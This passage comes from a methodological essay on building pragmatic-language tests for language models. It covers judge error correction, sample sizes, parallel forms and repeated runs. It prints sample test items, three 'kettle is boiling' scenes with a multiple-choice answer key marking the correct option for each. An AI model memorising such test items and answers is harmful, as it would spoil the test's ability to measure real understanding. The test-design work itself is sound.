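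In the example, (0.741 + 0.555 − 1) / 0.493 gives back the true 60 percent. The judge's error rates are hard to estimate, though. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a sample of 200 answers contains only about 20 wrong ones. If the judge catches 11 of those, its true rate of catching wrong answers could be anywhere from about 34 to 74 percent. Lee and colleagues therefore advise sampling more of whichever kind of answer, right or wrong, adds most to the uncertainty.

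One way to get more wrong answers is to include some from a weaker model, but the judge's error rates may be different for that model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) had judges grade two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on difficult exam questions. In biology, one judge's shrinking factor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can reverse their ranking, and in this case study it produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. People therefore need to mark some answers from every model in a comparison.

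Ready-made LLM judges have particular trouble with implied meaning. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models interpret remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. One interviewer exclaimed, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Human raters gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave it 2, on the grounds that it added information "not explicitly stated".

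An implicature is never explicitly stated, so a judge that accepts only explicitly stated content will mark down correct answers on a pragmatic test. This is partly because the measure rewards answers for staying close to the source, and the example comes from the cases with the largest disagreements. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to screen out weak models and leaving the final decision to people.

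These findings suggest using multiple-choice answers for a pragmatic test's main score and the test-taker's explanations to show what kinds of mistakes it makes. Multiple-choice answers suit the main score because a program can mark them without a judge. People can mark a sample of each model's explanations.

### One remark in three scenes

In an example test of indirect requests, the test-taker reads a short scene in which Omar says to someone, "The kettle is boiling." The question is always "What, if anything, does Omar want Lena to do?" The words "if anything" avoid the kind of clue that "really" gives in the Hinting Task.

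- **Request:** Omar is kneading dough, and his hands are covered in flour. Lena is reading at a table beside the stove. He says to her, "The kettle is boiling."
- **Information:** Lena is on the phone to Omar, who is at home across town. She hears whistling and asks what it is. He says, "The kettle is boiling."
- **Someone else:** Omar is kneading dough, and Lena is reading at a table beside the stove. Omar turns to his son, who is standing next to her, and says, "The kettle is boiling."

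The five options are the same every time, in a random order.

| Option | Correct in | What it suggests in the other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the kettle off the heat | Request | The test-taker sees a request to Lena where there is none |
| Nothing; he is telling her what the noise is | Information | The test-taker takes the remark too literally or misses whom Omar is talking to |
| Nothing; he is talking to his son | Someone else | The test-taker has lost track of who is present |
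| Apologise for putting the kettle on | None | The test-taker sees hostility without evidence |
| Buy a new kettle | None | The test-taker is guessing or has misunderstood the scene |

A model that interprets every utterance as a request gets one scene in three right, and so does a model that interprets every utterance literally.

The scenes should differ only in ways that change the meaning. Arai and Ren point out that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request both indoors and outdoors, so moving the conversation to a garden would test nothing. The main change between the first and third scenes is the person Omar speaks to.

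Evidence from voice assistants supports including the third scene. *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026) tested models on recorded scenes, some with speech not meant for the assistant, and reports that models often responded to requests from a television or to people talking to each other. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, which made this kind of mistake least often, had an error rate 26 percentage points above its average when the speech came from a recording or from people in the background. The models were also about 7 to 8 points worse than their averages at understanding users' indirect requests. A model can therefore respond to speech not meant for it and also take real requests too literally, and a single score for indirect requests would hide this.

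Before seeing the options, the test-taker explains in one or two sentences what Omar wants and which detail of the scene shows it. A correct interpretation earns one mark and a relevant detail earns another. For the first scene, "He wants her to take it off, because his hands are covered in flour" earns both. "He wants her to take it off, because kettles are dangerous" earns only the first, since it would be just as true in the phone call. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) describes a test with a similar requirement, in which a picture supplies the context and the model has to say which parts of it support its answer. The length limit should apply to people as well as models, because a long answer is more likely to include the right detail.

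The test should also have some items in which the test-taker speaks. For example, an item could say that Omar needs Lena's help with the kettle but doesn't want to sound bossy, and ask the test-taker what he could say. People can rate whether the suggestion would work. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* compared 14 models as judges and producers of language on three tasks and found that many were much better at judging. Models that judged an item correctly did not reliably produce a good answer to the same item.

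### Writers, readers and parallel forms

People should write the scenes. When Arai and Ren had people and GPT-4o write scenes for the same questions, GPT-4o's scene was more often the more surprising one, but the people's scenes led readers to the intended meaning more reliably, which matters more in a test than surprise. People took about two minutes on average to write a scene with its implied meaning. Checking the scenes takes longer. Arai and Ren's readers agreed with the intended meaning less often for requests and offers than for rhetorical questions and insults, so designers should expect to discard many request scenes.

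The checking requires two groups of people. The first group reads the scenes and chooses answers, and the designers keep only the scenes on which at least four in five people agree. A second group then takes the finished test to provide the human scores, which would be too high if they came from the first group.

The second group should take the test in the same form as the models do, reading the text on a screen where it stays in view and typing their answers. Each person should see only one of the three kettle scenes, because anyone who sees all three will notice what the test is about. The group should also include people of different ages and education levels, since both affect scores on clinical tests.

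The designers should write enough scenes for two forms of the test, publish one and keep the other private. The construction of APACS Brief is a good model. Bischetti and colleagues wrote new items that matched earlier ones on properties such as how familiar an expression is, and checked that none of them appeared in other tests that clinicians often use alongside APACS Brief. They then gave both forms to the same people and tested whether the average scores differed by less than a limit they had calculated. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can happen because the sample is too small.

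Longer forms should rank people more consistently than these two short ones, whose correlation was only 0.48. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to predict the effect of lengthening a test, gives a correlation of 0.82 between forms five times as long.

Keeping one form private also lets the designers detect whether a model was trained on the published items. If earlier models did equally well on both forms, but a model released a year after the published form does much better on that form than on the private one, its training data probably included the published items. The private form will not stay private forever, because testing a model over the internet sends the items to the company that runs it, so the designers need a supply of new scenes.

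### How many items does the test need?

Suppose one model gets 90 percent of all possible items of this kind right and another gets 95 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (80 percent power), with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, each model needs this many items:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05] / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 to the 80 percent power. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does this calculation.

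On the seven humour items in APACS, the better of these two models would score higher only about 40 percent of the time, tie 43 percent of the time, and score lower 16 percent of the time. Short tasks like this are still useful in a clinic because the differences there are larger. About 18 items are enough to distinguish a rate of 60 percent from one of 95 percent.

The figure of 430 assumes that the items are independent, but the three kettle scenes are not, because a model that misunderstands something about kettles may fail all three. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the margin of error on one reading test look a third of its true size. If results on scenes that share a remark had a correlation of 0.3, the test would need about 690 scenes, or 230 remarks with three scenes each.

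Other choices change the number as well:

- **Giving both models the same items** reduces it. Models tend to find the same items hard, so the researchers can compare them item by item. If the correlation between the two models' results were 0.5, the number would fall by almost half.
- **Using a weak judge** increases it. With a judge that errs as often as GPT-4o did on ABaCo, the gap between 90 and 95 percent shrinks to about 2.5 points, and finding it takes about 2,300 answers per model.
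- **Comparing many models** also increases it. Eight models make 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, one or two pairs would probably seem to differ. *evalci* includes standard corrections for this.

One person can't read all 690 scenes, but the researchers can divide them among participants. If each person reads 40 scenes and 20 people read each scene, the human sample needs 345 people.

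### Repeated runs

A model's answers vary from run to run and with the wording of the instructions, so researchers should run each item several times, for example twice with each of three wordings.

Running each item more times is not a substitute for adding items. Miller calculates that when a model's chances of answering the items correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs reduce the variance of the total score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which items happen to be on the test. The researchers should average the runs for each item before any other analysis. Counting six runs of 430 items as 2,580 independent results would make the margin of error look far too small.

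Many researchers set a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero so that the answers hardly vary. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model that way, because it can change the average score and even make it less precise.

The report should give the score for each wording as well as the average. If a model scores 94 percent with one wording and 81 percent with another, the average of 87.5 doesn't show that its success depends on the wording. This matters because ordinary users don't try three prompts and keep the best result.

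### What to take from the clinic

The error profile is the most useful thing to take from clinical practice. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of the scenes right. One makes most of its mistakes by missing requests, and the other by seeing requests that nobody made. For an assistant that can send messages and delete files, the first is safer, because a user can repeat a missed request.

Researchers can also compare test results with real conversations, as clinicians do, if the chatbot's users agree. People mark every hint the user made and whether the chatbot responded to it. They also mark each time the chatbot responded to a hint the user didn't make. If the models that do best on the test don't make the fewest mistakes in these conversations, the test is a poor guide for choosing a chatbot.

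Two other clinical practices, age equivalents and stopping rules, should not be used with models. Age equivalents describe the typical order and pace of children's development, which models don't follow. Stopping rules work only if items get harder in the same order for every test-taker, which was not true of InstructGPT on CELF-5. Models don't get tired, so researchers should give them every item.

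A maximum rate for a particular mistake, such as acting on a request that nobody made, is a more useful standard for a chatbot than an impairment cut-off, which is too low. If a model makes no such mistake in 300 independent scenes, testers can be 95 percent confident that its rate on similar scenes is below 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, an assistant receiving 50 remarks a day that could be mistaken for requests would still make this mistake about every other day.
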